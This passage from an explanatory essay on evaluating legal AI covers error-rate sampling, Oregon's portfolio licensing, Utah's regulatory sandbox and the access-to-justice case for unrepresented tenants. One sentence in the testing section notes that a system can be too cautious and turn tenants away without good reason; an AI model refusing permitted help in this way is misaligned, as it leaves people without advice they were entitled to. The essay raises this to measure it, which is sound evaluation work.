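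The next part of the test checks whether the system refuses or refers people when it should. Testers can include tenants who live in another state, whose deadline is tomorrow, or who mention halfway through that the landlord has also started to evict them. Suppose 5% of the people who use the service have a problem outside its scope, and the system turns away 90% of them. Out of 10,000 users, 50 then get help that the system isn't fit to give. If all 50 come to harm, they account for half the serious errors that a 1% limit allows, even if the system makes no mistakes within its scope. A system can also be too cautious, so testers should count the tenants it turns away without good reason.

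Reviewers can't foresee every way that advice will go wrong, so somebody has to find out what happened to the clients. This is fairly easy for deposit disputes, because it is clear within a year or so whether the tenant got the money. It may take decades for wills, since a badly drafted will often causes no trouble until the person who made it dies. Regulators therefore have good reason to begin with work whose results appear quickly and whose mistakes have a limited cost, as in small debt claims.

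The company has to test again after every substantial change. A new version can redo all the old matters overnight, and lawyers need to read only the answers that differ in substance from the previous version's. But developers will fit the system to matters they have seen, so each round also needs some new ones.

### How many matters are enough

Suppose that reviewers look at 300 randomly chosen matters and find no serious errors. This doesn't show that the system never makes one. If it makes a serious error in 1% of matters, it has a 99% chance of getting through each one safely, and its chance of getting through all 300 is:

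0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A system with an error rate above 1% would be even less likely to complete 300 matters without an error, so 300 clean matters support a rate below about 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean matters, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is also about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean matters gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

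If the reviewers do find errors, the test supports only a higher limit:

| Matters reviewed | No serious errors | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 3.0% | below 4.7% | below 6.2% |
| 300 | below 1.0% | below 1.6% | below 2.1% |
| 1,000 | below 0.30% | below 0.47% | below 0.63% |
| 3,000 | below 0.10% | below 0.16% | below 0.21% |

A small test can also fail a good system. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 matters without an error. A developer with a good product would therefore want a larger test that allows a few mistakes.

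The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss half of them, finding none in 300 matters supports a rate below 2%, not 1%. It also assumes that the matters in the test are like those the system will handle later. A kind of problem that comes up once in 1,000 matters will appear about three times in a test of 3,000, which is too few to show whether the system handles it well. If someone could lose their home because the system mishandled such a problem, testers should collect extra examples and report those results separately.

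If two lawyers each spend an hour on every one of the 3,000 matters, the review takes 6,000 hours, or about three years for one person working full time. A company with many thousands of clients can afford that. A serious-error rate of 0.1% isn't too strict a standard at that size, because with 100,000 clients a year it still means 100 serious errors.

No state asks human candidates for such evidence, but courts have long experience of how law graduates behave in practice, and one bad lawyer can harm only a limited number of clients.

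### Oregon's portfolios and Utah's sandbox

Oregon already licenses some people on the basis of client work. Under its Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, law graduates work for 675 hours under a licensed lawyer and submit a portfolio to the state's bar examiners instead of taking the bar exam, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program*. Merritt and colleagues report that the portfolio includes evidence of counselling clients and negotiating. The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025) requires more than one examiner to grade each candidate's work over time and calls for safeguards against bias and conflicts of interest.

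An AI system could go through something similar. It would handle real matters while a lawyer checked all its work before it reached the client, and recorded each correction. Clients would be as safe as they are with any supervised assistant, and the corrections would show what would have reached them without the lawyer. Law firms that use AI could collect this evidence now, since their lawyers should already be correcting its work.

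Some of Oregon's rules would have to change for an AI. Software can draft a letter in seconds, so a regulator would count matters instead of hours and make sure they were varied. Oregon's candidates compile their own portfolios, but an AI company should have to submit a random sample of its system's work. Supervisors would also need a reason to stay alert, because a lawyer who has approved 200 good letters in a row may hardly read the next one.

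Oregon's programme has so far produced too few graduates to show how safe they are. In 2024, Merritt and colleagues called it too small to assess. Its first group of successful candidates had five people, while 270 passed the ordinary exam in July 2025, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025). Even if none of those five ever makes a serious mistake, the calculation used for the 300 matters would support only the conclusion that fewer than 45% of such lawyers make one.

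Utah's approach is closer to what an AI company would need, because it covers businesses as well as people. In August 2020 the state's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved companies offer legal services in ways the normal rules forbid, provided they report on the results. Companies owned by non-lawyers and companies that deliver legal help through software can apply. The regulator looks for three kinds of harm: the client gets a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fails to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys a service they don't need.

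In its reports, Utah's regulator has compared the number of complaints about harm with the number of services delivered, and complaints have been rare. Complaint counts are better than no data, but they are a poor measure of bad legal advice because clients often can't recognise it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim, she may give up. Suppose a sandbox receives one complaint per 5,000 services, but only one in 20 harmed clients complains. The true rate of harm is then one in 250. To find the harm that clients don't report, a regulator needs lawyers to review a random sample of matters, including those of clients who seem satisfied.

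A system needs clients before anyone can follow up on how they fared, but nobody wants to give it many before seeing the results. Unlike an exam, a sandbox solves this problem by letting a regulator begin with a few hundred clients and small sums of money, then raise the limits as the evidence comes in.

### People who have no lawyer

Some people reject the comparison with lawyers. They argue that most people who would use an AI system for a small legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so regulators should ask whether the system is better than no legal help.

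Many people are in this position. Lou and Shin report that American state courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, around three-quarters of which involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York's eviction courts, 98% of tenants had no lawyer in 2013. Young says Taquidir couldn't afford one either, and that without Garfield her case "would not have existed". When the SRA approved the firm, the SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, said regulators "cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on such innovations.

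The argument is strong because a system can make many mistakes and still help. Suppose 100 tenants each have a good defence against eviction. On their own, 20 keep their homes. With an AI system, 45 do, even though it gives seriously wrong advice to 10 of the other 55. A lawyer with that record would not stay in practice long, but if the system were banned, 25 more tenants would lose their homes.

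However, some people who use such a system would otherwise have a lawyer. According to Nippon, Dela Torre had one, who correctly told her that she couldn't reopen her case, and she dismissed him after consulting ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. Some of these people would probably not have gone to court before generative AI. Others might have hired a lawyer, and for them the system should still be compared with a lawyer.

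People without a lawyer are also the least able to protect themselves from a system's mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. They are more likely to leave out an important fact and to miss it when the answer doesn't account for one they mentioned. Lou and Shin fear that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers know what to ask.

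Bad filings harm other people too. Nippon says it had to deal with more than 60 filings in a dispute it had already settled, and someone at the court had to read them. Comparing legal AI with having no lawyer leaves out these harms unless someone measures them.

The access argument is still a good reason to accept a higher error rate where the alternative is no help. A regulator might require an error rate below 0.1% for wills, which people can usually pay a lawyer to write, but accept 5% for tenants who would otherwise face a landlord's lawyer alone. But an exam score can't show that a system gets people better results than no help, just as it can't show that the system is as good as a lawyer.

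Researchers could test directly whether a legal AI can practise unsupervised. Courts could offer an AI system to a random half of the tenants who arrive without a lawyer, and give the other half the usual leaflets. After a year, researchers would count how many in each group had kept their homes and how many had lost a right they could have used, and measure how much extra work the filings had made for everyone else.
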